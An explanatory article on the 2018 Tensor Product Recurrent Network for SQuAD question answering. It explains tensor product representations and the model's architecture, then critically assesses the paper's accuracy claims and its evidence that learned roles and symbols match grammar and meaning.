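# TPRN: the 2018 question-answering network of Palangi, Smolensky, He and Deng, and its claim to learn grammar

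## What was the paper trying to show?

The Tensor Product Recurrent Network (TPRN) is a neural network that answers questions about a passage of text. Hamid Palangi, Paul Smolensky, Xiaodong He and Li Deng introduced it in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* (2018). For each word it reads, the network must select a symbol from one learned list and a role from another. The paper reported that after training, the symbols resembled word meanings and the roles resembled grammatical categories, although the training included no grammatical labels. It also reported no loss of accuracy.

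Palangi, Smolensky, He and Deng posted a draft of the paper in May 2017 as *Deep Learning of Grammatically-Interpretable Representations Through Question-Answering* (2017), then revised and retitled it that September. Later that year, a workshop paper, *Grammatically-Interpretable Learned Representations in Deep NLP Models* (2017), presented TPRN alongside a related network that writes captions for images. The final version appeared at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in New Orleans in February 2018. By then Deng had left Microsoft Research, where the other three worked, for the investment firm Citadel.

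The abstract's claim about accuracy changed between draft and publication, as did the title. In the draft, the authors conceded "a few percentage-point reduction in accuracy" compared with the model they had modified. In the published version, they wrote that "no performance penalty need be paid". The first statement is about a network with 100 symbols and 20 roles, and the second is about a larger one with 600 symbols and 100 roles.

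The paper starts from a mismatch between two kinds of description. After a network reads a word, its internal state is a list of numbers, which can take any value and need not correspond to anything a person has a name for. Explanations in English or in linguistics use categories, such as "plural" or "subject". Palangi and colleagues observed that most attempts to connect the two rely on the network's inputs or outputs. A researcher finds the inputs that activate a given neuron, or the outputs it promotes, and infers a meaning from those.

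Palangi, Smolensky, He and Deng planned to build a place for categories into the network and let training fill it. They fixed the number of symbols and roles and added a training penalty that favours selecting one of each per word. Training determined everything else about the symbols and roles. Finding symbols and roles in a trained TPRN is therefore not a discovery, because the designers put them there. The open question was whether their contents would match categories that linguists had arrived at by other means.

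The authors also argued that, because children learn language without grammatical labels, TPRN's success would make it more plausible that the abstract notions of linguistics describe something in speakers' minds. That is a long step, because TPRN's situation resembles a child's mainly in that neither is given grammatical labels. TPRN learned from tens of thousands of written questions with the answers marked, and it began with word vectors called GloVe, which other researchers had computed from how often words appear near each other in large bodies of text.

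### Tensor product representations

The format built into TPRN is much older than the network. Smolensky outlined it in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) and worked out the theory in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). The 1990 paper began as a reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks were inadequate as models of the mind because of how they represent things. Smolensky wanted to show how a network could hold symbolic structure, such as a string or the tree of a sentence, while still computing with numbers in parallel. He thought a network that merely ran a conventional symbolic program would be just as brittle as the program.

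Suppose a network represents *cats* as the vector (2,1) and *dogs* as (1,3), and stores a sentence by adding the vectors for its nouns. It would store both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" as (3,4), which doesn't show who chases whom.

Many networks of the 1980s got round this with a separate bank of units for each position. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven banks for seven neighbouring letters. Smolensky's alternative was to give the position, or role, a vector of its own. Let *subject* be (1,0) and *object* be (0,1). Binding a word to a role means multiplying every component of the word's vector by every component of the role's vector, an operation called the outer product (or tensor product) and written ⊗. The results then go into a single sum:

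$$
\text{cats}\otimes\text{subject}+\text{dogs}\otimes\text{object}=
\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=
\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}
$$

The matrix for "cats chase dogs" has rows (2,1) and (1,3). Swapping the nouns gives a matrix with rows (1,2) and (3,1), so the two sentences no longer have the same representation. In general, the tensor product representation (TPR) of a structure is the sum $\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\otimes\mathbf{r}_i$, where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the vector of a symbol, or "filler", and $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the vector of the role it fills.

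The matrix also gives its contents back. To find the subject of the first sentence, multiply its matrix by the subject vector:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\text{cats}
$$

The same multiplication on the second matrix gives (1,3), which is *dogs*. Smolensky's name for this step is unbinding.

With role vectors as simple as (1,0) and (0,1), each noun occupies its own column, which amounts to the old separate banks. The method is useful when the role vectors overlap. If *object* were (1,1) instead, the matrix for "cats chase dogs" would have the rows (3,1) and (4,3), and multiplying it by the subject vector would give (3,4), a blend of both nouns. Multiplying it by (1,−1) would give (2,1) again, the vector for *cats*, because (1,−1) has a product of 1 with *subject* and 0 with *object*. Smolensky proved that such an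 unbinding vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

TPRN makes lighter use of this method. It forms one binding per word, so it never has to separate several bindings that have been added together. The smaller network could not separate them reliably, because its 20 role vectors have only ten components each and at most ten of them can be linearly independent. Palangi and colleagues wrote that the model uses TPRs "to only a modest degree", as a first step towards networks that would process whole structures.

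In the 1990 theory, the theorist chooses the roles, and the choice matters. Smolensky compared two ways of assigning roles to the letters of a string. One has a role for each position (first letter, second letter), and the other has a role for each pair of neighbours ("between *x* and *y*"). Roles based on immediate neighbours cannot distinguish *aaa* from *aaaa*. Positional roles fail when a network stores two strings at once, because *ab* with *cd* gives the same sum as *ad* with *cb*.

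Smolensky also anticipated an objection from his own side of the debate. Children somehow learn to represent sentences without instruction, so perhaps a network with the right learning rule could find its own representation without a theorist designing one. He answered that the learning methods of the day were too weak. Even if they improved, he added, someone would still have to explain how the result worked, and observing trained networks had not been enough to explain far simpler ones. TPRN is a compromise between the two positions. Training now determines what the roles are for, but the format of the representation is fixed, so researchers know where to look for them.

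### An earlier attempt at question answering

A year and a half before the TPRN draft, Smolensky, He and Deng had already applied TPRs to question answering. Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, took on bAbI, a collection of twenty kinds of artificial puzzle from Facebook. In a typical one, Mary gets the football, then travels to the garden, and the question is where the football is. The authors encoded "the football belongs to Mary" as the outer product $\mathbf{f}\mathbf{m}^\top$ and "Mary belongs to the garden" as $\mathbf{m}\mathbf{g}^\top$. Multiplying the two matrices performs the inference:

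$$
(\mathbf{f}\mathbf{m}^\top)(\mathbf{m}\mathbf{g}^\top)=\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{m})\mathbf{g}^\top=\mathbf{f}\mathbf{g}^\top
$$

Mary's vector has length 1, so $\mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{m}$ equals 1 and Mary drops out. What remains places the football in the garden. The method scored 100% on eighteen of the twenty kinds of puzzle and at least 99.5% on the other two. On path finding, which requires working out a route between two rooms, the best earlier result listed in the paper for systems trained on 1,000 examples was 36%, although one system had reached 87% with 10,000.

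Lee and colleagues did not learn any of those vectors or use the answers in the training data to tune anything. They assumed a vector of length 1 for each person, object and place. For path finding, they started from a random vector for one location and computed the rest with matrices for north, south, east and west. An off-the-shelf parser analysed the sentences, without error because the vocabulary was tiny, and rules the team had designed turned the analysis into outer products. Their companion paper, *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016), set out the general theory and again took the parser and the symbol vectors as given.

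The near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence that TPRs can support inference once somebody has supplied the structure, but no evidence that a network could find the structure itself. For TPRN, Palangi and his colleagues dropped the parser and the predefined vectors, and moved from artificial puzzles to ordinary prose.

### The task

The prose came from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers in the text. The dataset has 107,785 questions on 536 articles. For example, one paragraph describes how precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". Every answer is a stretch of the passage, so a system only needs to find where it starts and ends.

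Researchers grade these answers with two scores. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that match a person's answer word for word. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "returned to Earth" and a system marks "to Earth", it scores 0 for EM. Its F1 is 0.8, the harmonic mean of the proportion of its words that are correct (all of them) and the proportion of the correct answer's words that it found (two of three). *SQuAD* first reported human performance as an F1 of 86.8%. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives later figures of 82.3% for EM and 91.2% for F1.

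There was some reason to expect that understanding grammar would help with this task. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions by hand and found that in 64.1% of them, the sentence with the answer had a different syntactic structure from the question, even after rephrasing. Their baseline, a statistical model with hand-designed features, did worse as the difference in structure grew, while people did not. But a system can do well by matching words, and the scoring doesn't test whether it can identify a subject or a verb.

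Palangi and colleagues built TPRN by taking Bidirectional Attention Flow (BiDAF), a strong SQuAD model that Minjoon Seo and colleagues had published in 2016, and replacing one of its six layers with units that produce TPRs. They also used BiDAF as the baseline for comparison. They wanted a system that performed well enough for its internal states to be worth interpreting, and said explicitly that they were not aiming for the top score on SQuAD.

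### The two hypotheses

In the draft, the authors at first call the roles "slots", because a slot has no function to name before training. Their hypotheses are about word tokens, which are single occurrences of a word in a text. If *who* appears twice in a question, it counts as two tokens, which the network may treat differently.

The first hypothesis was that the tokens for which the trained network selects a given symbol would be related in meaning. *Australia*, for instance, should get a symbol that has to do with places. The second was that tokens that share a role would be related in grammar. The authors expected roles for the subject or agent of a sentence, its object, and the phrase that narrows down what a question asks for, such as "how many teams".

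The first claim, about meaning, was more likely to hold, because TPRN starts from GloVe vectors, which already place words of similar meaning near one another. These vectors help less with the second claim, about grammar, because GloVe gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. To assign *dogs* one role when the dogs are chasing and another when they are being chased, TPRN has to use the surrounding words. Training rewards marking the right stretch of text and, through the added penalty, selecting close to one symbol and one role per word. It does not directly reward roles that match grammar, and roles that sorted words by length or by distance from the start of the question would have satisfied the penalty equally well.

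## How does TPRN read a question, and what did interpretability cost?

TPRN is BiDAF with one layer exchanged, so BiDAF's machinery still does most of the work of finding an answer. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, arranged that machinery in six layers:

1. The character embedding layer computes 100 numbers from each word's spelling.
2. The word embedding layer looks up the word's GloVe vector, which is another 100 numbers.
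3. The contextual embedding layer adjusts each word's vector to the words around it.
4. The attention flow layer compares every word of the passage with every word of the question, and adds to each passage word the parts of the question that bear on it.
5. The modeling layer reads through the passage again with that information included.
6. The output layer gives each word of the passage a probability of starting the answer and another of ending it.

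Palangi and colleagues replaced BiDAF's contextual embedding layer, which they call the phrase-embedding layer. The original layer consists of two long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), one reading the text forwards and the other backwards. An LSTM carries a list of numbers from word to word as its memory, and its gates set how much of each number to keep, change and pass on.

This layer already sorts words by how a text uses them. Seo and colleagues looked up which passage words had vectors closest to that of *Who* in a question. Before the contextual layer, the closest included *he*, *had* and *she*. After it, they included *John*, *Thomas* and *person*. The layer also separated two uses of the word *May*. But in an LSTM the sorting is implicit in 200 unlabelled numbers per word, so a researcher has to search for it. TPRN has to select from a list of symbols and a list of roles for each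 word, and researchers can inspect those selections.

### From a word to a matrix

Take the forward-reading half of TPRN as it reaches *teams* in "how many teams". It has two inputs. One is a vector $\mathbf{w}^{(t)}$ for the word itself, which combines the GloVe vector with the character features. The other is $\mathbf{v}^{(t-1)}$, the matrix it has just computed for *many*, written out as a single list (the "vec" below). From these it computes two attention vectors, which hold the weights on the symbols and on the roles:

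$$
\mathbf{a}_S^{(t)}=\sigma\!\left(W^S_{in}\mathbf{w}^{(t)}+W^S_{rec}\,\mathrm{vec}(\mathbf{v}^{(t-1)})+\mathbf{b}_S\right)
$$

$$
\mathbf{a}_R^{(t)}=\sigma\!\left(W^R_{in}\mathbf{w}^{(t)}+W^R_{rec}\,\mathrm{vec}(\mathbf{v}^{(t-1)})+\mathbf{b}_R\right)
$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the lists $\mathbf{b}$, which are the same for the question and the passage. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first word has no predecessor, so $\mathbf{v}$ starts at zero.

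The sigmoid sets each weight separately, so TPRN's equations allow full weight on three symbols at once, or on none. BiDAF's own attention layer instead uses a softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest.

In the 100-symbol network, $\mathbf{a}_S$ has 100 weights and $\mathbf{a}_R$ has 20. The network keeps its learned symbol vectors as the columns of a matrix $S$, which is 10 by 100, and its role vectors as the columns of $R$, which is 10 by 20. Multiplying by the attention vectors gives a weighted mixture of symbols, $\mathbf{s}=S\mathbf{a}_S$, and a weighted mixture of roles, $\mathbf{r}=R\mathbf{a}_R$. TPRN then binds the two with the outer product:

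$$
\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{s}\,\mathbf{r}^\top=S\left(\mathbf{a}_S\mathbf{a}_R^\top\right)R^\top=S\,B\,R^\top
$$

The 100 by 20 binding matrix $B=\mathbf{a}_S\mathbf{a}_R^\top$ records the selection, but the later layers receive only the 10 by 10 matrix $\mathbf{v}$.

A miniature version has two symbols, (2,1) and (1,3), and two roles, (1,0) and (0,1). Suppose the attention vectors for some word are (0.9,0.1) for the symbols and (1,0) for the roles. The mixture of symbols is 0.9 × (2,1) + 0.1 × (1,3) = (1.9,1.2), and the role is simply (1,0), so

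$$
B=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\mathbf{v}=\begin{pmatrix}1.9&0\\1.2&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

In the running text of both versions of the paper, Palangi and colleagues mistakenly write $\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{a}_S\mathbf{a}_R^\top$, which is the formula for $B$. The two cannot be equal, because $B$ has 2,000 entries and $\mathbf{v}$ has 100. The numbered equation in the paper is correct.

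The difference also matters for interpretation. Researchers read the attention vectors to find out what TPRN selected, but the attention flow layer receives only $\mathbf{v}$. Because 100 symbol vectors share ten dimensions, different mixtures of symbols can produce the same $\mathbf{s}$, and the later layers could not distinguish them. This matters less the closer the attention is to selecting a single symbol.

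The backward half of the layer works the same way but reads the text from end to start. Palangi and colleagues interpreted the roles using the forward half as it read questions. In that half, a word's role can depend only on that word and the ones before it.

The outer product also restricts what the layer can pass on. BiDAF's LSTMs and the 100-symbol network each pass on 100 numbers per word in each direction. TPRN passes on 100 too, but it computes them from only ten numbers in $\mathbf{s}$ and ten in $\mathbf{r}$, so some loss of accuracy would not be surprising.

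TPRN makes only one binding per word and represents a sentence as a sequence of separate matrices, whereas a full TPR would add them all into one. The next layer treats each matrix as a plain list of numbers, and no layer is designed to unbind them. Palangi and colleagues still split each word into a symbol and a role so that the design could scale up to full TPR systems.

### The push towards a single choice

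During training, the loss that TPRN minimises is BiDAF's usual measure of error plus a quantization term. For each word, the term adds up a penalty on the symbol attention and the same penalty on the role attention:

$$
Q_a(\mathbf{a})=\sum_i a_i^2(1-a_i)^2+\Big(\sum_i a_i^2-1\Big)^2
$$

The sum on the left is zero only when every weight is 0 or 1. The bracket on the right is zero only when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Both vanish together when the vector is one-hot. With two items to choose from, the penalty works out as follows:

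| Attention vector | Left-hand sum | Right-hand bracket | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 0.0486 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows show why the formula needs the right-hand bracket. Without it, the penalty for selecting everything or nothing would be as low as the penalty for selecting one item.

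Palangi and colleagues multiplied the penalty term by 0.00001 before adding it to the loss. At that weight, an even split between two symbols adds less than four millionths to the loss. For comparison, a network that gives a probability of one half to the correct start of an answer, and one half to the correct end, has a loss of about 1.39. The penalty grows quickly with the number of active symbols. If all 100 symbols had an attention weight of 0.5, it would be about 582, or 0.006 after weighting. So the term mainly discourages attention spread over many symbols, and does very little to turn nearly one-hot attention into exactly one-hot attention. Palangi and colleagues wrote that their results were not very sensitive to the term's weight. They published no run without the term, so its contribution to interpretability is unknown.

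The term acts only in training. After training, nothing forces the network to choose one symbol or one role, and Palangi et al. describe the attention vectors as approximately one-hot. When they sorted words by role, they used cut-offs between 0.18 and 0.65 on a normalised weight, depending on the role and the words, which suggests that many weights were well below 1.

Palangi and his colleagues chose soft selection because they hypothesized that a network could gain the advantages of discrete categories, which combine freely, without their rigidity. A word that fits two categories imperfectly can then belong partly to each. Soft selection also suits the training method, which improves a network through many small adjustments and needs each one to have a small effect on the loss. Most small adjustments would not change a hard choice between symbols at all, and the few that did would change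 it abruptly.

### What happened to the accuracy?

| Network | Dev. EM | Dev. F1 | Test EM | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, as Seo and colleagues reported it | 67.7 | 77.3 | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| BiDAF, as Palangi and colleagues re-ran it | 62.8 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 76.8 |
| 100-symbol network (2017 draft) | – | – | 65.34 | 74.86 |
| 600-symbol network (2018 paper) | 63.8 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.3 |

SQuAD has public development questions and secret test questions. In the draft, Palangi and colleagues don't say which set their scores come from, but the BiDAF scores they print alongside are its published test scores. If TPRN's are test scores too, the 100-symbol network scored 2.7 points lower than BiDAF on EM and 2.4 lower on F1. They considered this good enough to assume that the network had learned suitable representations. They also noted that they had kept settings tuned for BiDAF, which put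 TPRN at some disadvantage.

The published network has 600 symbols and 100 roles. Its symbol vectors have 15 components and its role vectors have ten, so $\mathbf{v}$ is 15 by 10 and passes on 150 numbers per word in each direction, compared with BiDAF's 100. The network also has gates like those of an LSTM. It scored half a point below BiDAF on both measures on the test questions, and about one point above it on the development questions.

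The gap narrowed partly because the BiDAF baseline score fell. In the draft, Palangi and colleagues compared TPRN with the scores that Seo and colleagues had published. For the final version, they ran the BiDAF code themselves and got test scores 0.9 points lower in EM and 0.5 lower in F1. TPRN's EM deficit shrank by about 2.2 points between versions, 1.3 from its own improvement and 0.9 from the lower BiDAF score. Re-running a baseline is normal practice, and arguably fairer than copying its scores from another paper. Against the published scores, though, the 600-symbol network is behind by 1.4 points in EM and 1.0 in F1.

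These differences are small. The test set has 9,533 questions, according to the South Korean internet company Naver, so half a point is about 48 answers. Each score comes from a single model, and training the same design again can shift the result by as much. A separate version of BiDAF from the Allen Institute for AI has 67.6 EM and 77.2 F1 on Stanford's leaderboard. The 600-symbol network is still below all three BiDAF results on both measures, so a small loss of accuracy is more likely than none. The other phrase in the abstract, "performs comparably", is fair.

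The development scores are harder to explain. The re-run BiDAF got 62.8 EM and 73.5 F1, which is 4.9 and 3.8 points below what Seo and colleagues reported for the same questions. Naver's re-implementation of BiDAF reached 68.1 and 77.8. Poor training probably doesn't explain the re-run's low scores, because it should have lowered the test score too, and that was close to the original.

A likely explanation is in the instructions that accompany the BiDAF code, the Allen Institute for AI's *Bi-directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. The code prints scores from a stricter scheme than SQuAD's official one, and users have to run a separate program to get the official scores. Palangi and colleagues don't say which scheme they used for the development questions. If they used the printed scores for both networks, TPRN's one-point lead is still a like-for-like comparison, but the scores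 shouldn't be compared with anyone else's. Stanford scores the secret test questions itself, so the problem would not have affected the test scores, which are better evidence that TPRN matches BiDAF.

BiDAF was also no longer the best model. It led the leaderboard in late 2016, but by July 2017 a single model of DCN+, the Salesforce system that Palangi and colleagues named as the best at the time of writing, had 74.9 EM and 82.8 F1. *ANNA* (Jun, Jang and colleagues, 2022) later reached 90.6 EM and 95.7 F1 on the same test, well above the human scores. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether TPR units would perform as well as LSTMs inside a stronger reader. Even within BiDAF, the LSTMs that TPRN keeps in the modeling layer may make up for some of what the restricted layer loses.

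### Two networks, one claim

A larger difficulty, which Palangi and colleagues do not discuss, is that the accuracy and the interpretations come from different networks. They give both configurations in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they describe a single "proposed model" that is interpretable and performs comparably to BiDAF. They keep the draft's findings about roles and symbols, with the same percentages, but omit its accuracy figures for the network that produced those findings.

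None of this counts against those findings. A network that gets about 65% of its answers exactly right is accurate enough to be worth examining, and what its roles track does not depend on how another network scores. But it does weaken the claim that interpretability came without a loss of accuracy. The only published figure for that loss in the network Palangi and his colleagues interpreted is the draft's, about two and a half points, and they published no analysis of the symbols or roles in the network that nearly matches BiDAF.

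The smaller network's interpretability doesn't show that the larger one is just as easy to interpret, though it might well be. With five times as many roles, the larger network could spread a category such as "plural" over several of them, or learn distinctions that linguists have no name for. The gates may also make TPRN harder to interpret. Palangi and colleagues describe them in one sentence, as identical to an LSTM cell's and applied to $\mathbf{v}$. An LSTM's gates scale each number separately and blend in a memory of earlier words. If TPRN's gates do the same, the matrix that reaches the later layers is generally no longer the outer product of one symbol vector and one role vector, so a researcher who knows which symbol and role the network selected for a word knows only part of what it passed on.

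## Do the learned roles and symbols match grammar and meaning?

To interpret the roles, Palangi and colleagues took the 20 role weights of each word in a question, from the forward half of the 100-symbol network, and rescaled them so that their squares add up to 1. They counted a word as selecting a role if its rescaled weight was above a threshold, which they chose separately for each role. Then they looked at the words that had selected the role and asked what those words had in common. They described five roles this way:

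| Role | Interpretation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Determiner | 96% of words with a weight above 0.65 are determiners; 70% of *a*, *an* and *the* select the role |
| 17 | Predicate | 82% of words that select the role are verbs or adjectives; 4% of verbs select it |
| 10 | Plural | Every *areas* is above 0.25 and every *area* is below |
| 1 | Question phrase | Examples such as "how many teams" |
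| 6 | Subject | 111 of 124 *he* and all 77 *they* are above the threshold, against 1 of 27 *him* and none of 34 *them* |

A sixth role, number 7, comes up only in a test on the name "Doctor Who". Palangi and his colleagues published no interpretation of the other fourteen roles.

Role 9 has the most solid figures, but the 96% overstates how well it matches determiners, because a role that responded only to *the* would score 100% on that measure. How often the network assigns role 9 to a determiner is more informative, and this varies a lot: 76% of the time for *the*, 52% for *an*, 46% for *a* and 36% for *its*. Palangi and colleagues did not claim that role 9 was the only role for determiners.

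Role 17 groups verbs with adjectives, which makes sense in logic, where "runs" and "is tall" both state something about a subject. A word in role 17 is probably a predicate, but the network assigns the role to only one verb in 25, so a word outside it could still be a predicate.

The evidence linking role 10 to plurals comes from one noun and a few pronouns. The role's average weight is 0.1 for both *he* and *him*, 0.4 for *they* and 0.6 for *them*. Palangi and his colleagues wrote that they had to compare particular words to see the difference, which suggests that no single threshold separates plurals from singulars across the vocabulary.

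Role 1 covers a stretch from a question word to roughly the first content word after it. Sometimes that stretch is a phrase, such as "what kind of buildings", and sometimes a fragment, such as "what was the American". Either would help a system work out what sort of answer to look for. The paper gives no figure for how often the stretch is a phrase.

The pronoun counts for role 6 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the threshold is 0.52 for *he* and *him* but 0.18 for *they* and *them*. At a weight of 0.3, *they* would count as a subject and *he* would not. The pronouns also have different forms as subjects and objects, so the network could separate them from the word alone. A noun such as *dogs*, which has the same form in both positions, would be a harder test, but Palangi et al. reported none.

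### The Doctor Who test

SQuAD has many questions about the television character Doctor Who, and Palangi and colleagues used them to compare TPRN with Stanford's part-of-speech tagger, a standard program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They argued that "Doctor Who" is a proper noun in "the first Doctor Who serial", where *first* describes the serial, but a common noun in "does the first Doctor Who see", where there are several Doctors. They found that TPRN tends to select role 7 for the common noun and not for the name. The last row of the table, which is not in the paper, shows what happens if one ignores the sentence and always answers "proper noun":

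| Method | Errors on 18 common nouns | Errors on 167 proper nouns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford tagger | 9 | 37 | 46 |
| TPRN's role 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Always "proper noun" | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The tagger is easy to beat, since it does much worse than a rule that requires no grammar. But TPRN also beats the rule and finds 13 of the 18 common nouns, so role 7 carries some information.

It is unclear what that information is. The forward half of the network assigns a role to *Doctor* or *Who* before it processes *serial* or *see*, so it can't use the word that, by Palangi and colleagues' own analysis, determines the distinction. Role 7 must therefore depend on something earlier in the question that happens to correlate with the distinction. Palangi and colleagues did not discuss this. They also picked role 7 out of 20 using the same 185 phrases they scored it on, all of which were about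 one character.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. The text describes 19 common-noun cases of the form "the *n*th Doctor Who", of which the tagger got 11 wrong and TPRN got 17 right. The table has only 18 common nouns in total, with nine tagger errors and 13 correct answers from TPRN.

They reported two smaller successes over the tagger. The tagger labelled the *Who* in "Doctor Who" as a question word all 167 times. TPRN kept it out of role 1 in 81% of cases and assigned all 30 real question words in the same sentences to that role. This is better evidence than the pronouns, because the word is the same and only its surroundings differ. In "to Doctor Who", the tagger labelled *Doctor* as a verb in four of five cases, while TPRN gave it almost no weight on role 17. But if only 4% of verbs select role 17, there is about an 82% chance that none of five real verbs would select it, so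 this second result shows very little.

### The symbols

For the symbols, Palangi and colleagues computed the mixture of symbols for each of the 120,950 word tokens in the validation set, then assigned each token the symbol whose vector was closest in direction to that mixture. They listed the closest tokens for each symbol, removed repeats and judged by eye whether the list made sense. Because each token gets only one symbol, the lists can't show whether its mixture was mostly one symbol or spread across several.

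Some of the lists are persuasive. The list for symbol 27, which the authors read as "occupation", includes *printmaker*, *composer*, *mathematician* and *guitarist*. It also includes *who* and *strict*, the latter being harder to explain. Symbol 6 covers places and governments, with *Brisbane*, *Scotland*, *Cyprus* and *territories*, but its list also includes *flexibility*. Symbol 11 accounts for 93% of the tokens of *is* and 98% of those of *be*. Other lists have no evident theme. The authors printed one of these, for symbol 2, which includes *phrase*, *wrong*, *God*, *the* and *spelled*.

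Some of the labels fit their symbols only loosely. Palangi and his colleagues called symbol 29 the "month of the year" symbol because the network selects it at least some of the time for ten of the twelve month names. It always does so for *March* and *June*, does so in 29% of cases for *January*, and never does for *May* and *September*. But of the 30 tokens closest to the symbol, 17 are years and only two are months (*March* and *Feb*). The rest include *kilometre*, *slavery* and *Rhine*. Symbol 61 is a separate "year" symbol, and *1953* is on both lists. The "finance / property" symbol likewise attracts *price*, *value* and *income*, but also *village*, *nation* and *detective*.

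The best test of the symbols is the word *who*, which the questions use in three ways. Palangi and his colleagues matched symbol 52 to the question word, 25 to the relative pronoun ("the actor who ...") and 98 to the name *Doctor Who*. All 1,062 question words in their table have symbol 52. So do all 18 question words that aren't at the start of a sentence, which shows that the symbol doesn't just mark the first word. The table counts 169 uses in the name (the text gives 167), and 126 of them have symbol 98.

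The symbols match relative pronouns poorly. Of the 45 relative pronouns, only 14 have the relative-pronoun symbol, while 26 have the name symbol. The network clearly separates *who* as a question word from its other uses, but barely separates those other uses from each other.

### Can a wrong symbol explain a wrong answer?

One question asks what type of television show *Doctor Who* is. TPRN assigned symbol 52 to *Who*, as if it were a question word. It answered "Time Lord", which would suit a question about who the Doctor is. Palangi and colleagues suggested that the wrong symbol caused the wrong answer, and that this might be the first time anyone had traced a deep network's output error to a specific internal error.

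They supported this with two rates, writing that TPRN makes this kind of mistake 44% of the time when it assigns the wrong symbol and 9% of the time when it correctly assigns symbol 98. The 44% is four out of nine cases, which they attributed to symbol 25, although their example is about symbol 52. They also described the nine cases as errors. If they are errors, 44% is a share of errors and can't be compared with an error rate of 9%. If nine is instead the number of questions, one fewer mistake would lower the rate to 33%. Even if the difference is reliable, it might exist because some questions are hard, making TPRN more likely to get both the symbol and the answer wrong.

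### How far can we trust the matches?

Palangi and colleagues named the categories after seeing which words fell into them. With 20 roles, adjustable thresholds and many linguistic categories to choose from, some matches would probably occur by chance. However, they had predicted roles for subjects and for question phrases, and roles 6 and 1 roughly fit. For several roles, they also gave percentages over all the relevant tokens, which is much better evidence than a handful of examples.

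The interpretations of the symbols rely more on lists of top examples, which later work has shown can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues took the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, a Google language model, and asked two annotators to look for a pattern. Both annotators found one for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions in the network's internal space, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. The patterns also changed with the text. One neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset and to dated historical events in another. All of TPRN's symbols and roles come from one dataset.

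A more basic problem is that TPRN's input vectors already contain much of what Palangi and colleagues found. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) reports that a simple classifier predicted parts of speech from GloVe vectors alone with 90.5% accuracy. Those vectors had 300 components and TPRN's have 100, but the same point applies. Seo and colleagues had also shown that the ten words closest to *January* in BiDAF's GloVe layer are all months, which is a cleaner grouping than TPRN's month symbol gives.

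This doesn't refute the claim that grammar can emerge without grammatical labels, because GloVe doesn't use any either. But training on question answering may have contributed less of the grammar. The evidence that GloVe can't explain comes from words that TPRN treats differently in different contexts, such as *who* and *Doctor*.

A comparison with an untrained network would have helped show how much the training contributed. One could keep the GloVe inputs, set TPRN's other weights at random, and see which of its 20 roles best matched "determiner". Zhang and Bowman (2018) used a similar control in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained classifiers to predict parts of speech from the internal states of LSTMs, and found that untrained LSTMs were only three percentage points behind the best trained ones. The gap became much larger when they gave the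 classifiers little data, which suggested that the classifiers had been memorising combinations of words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for that worry in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and checked whether a classifier, or "probe", could learn those labels too. One type of probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, so its high score was weak evidence about the network. A simpler probe scored 97.2% and 71.2% on the same two tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected that this one gives a word the same label in every context, unlike real grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents the test as a baseline.

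This particular comparison favours TPRN, because Palangi and colleagues trained no classifier, and a threshold on one number can't memorise a vocabulary. But an untrained TPRN could still have roles that look grammatical, since similar words have similar GloVe vectors and would tend to get similar weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared BERT with 100 randomised copies and found that only BERT's middle layers predicted parts of speech significantly better than the copies did. It attributed this result partly to information already present in the word vectors.

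Sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that breaks a network's internal state into a long list of features, have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that these features often get similar interpretability scores in trained and untrained networks. Other methods can pass such a test, however. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses a different method and reports no coherent features in untrained copies of three language models.

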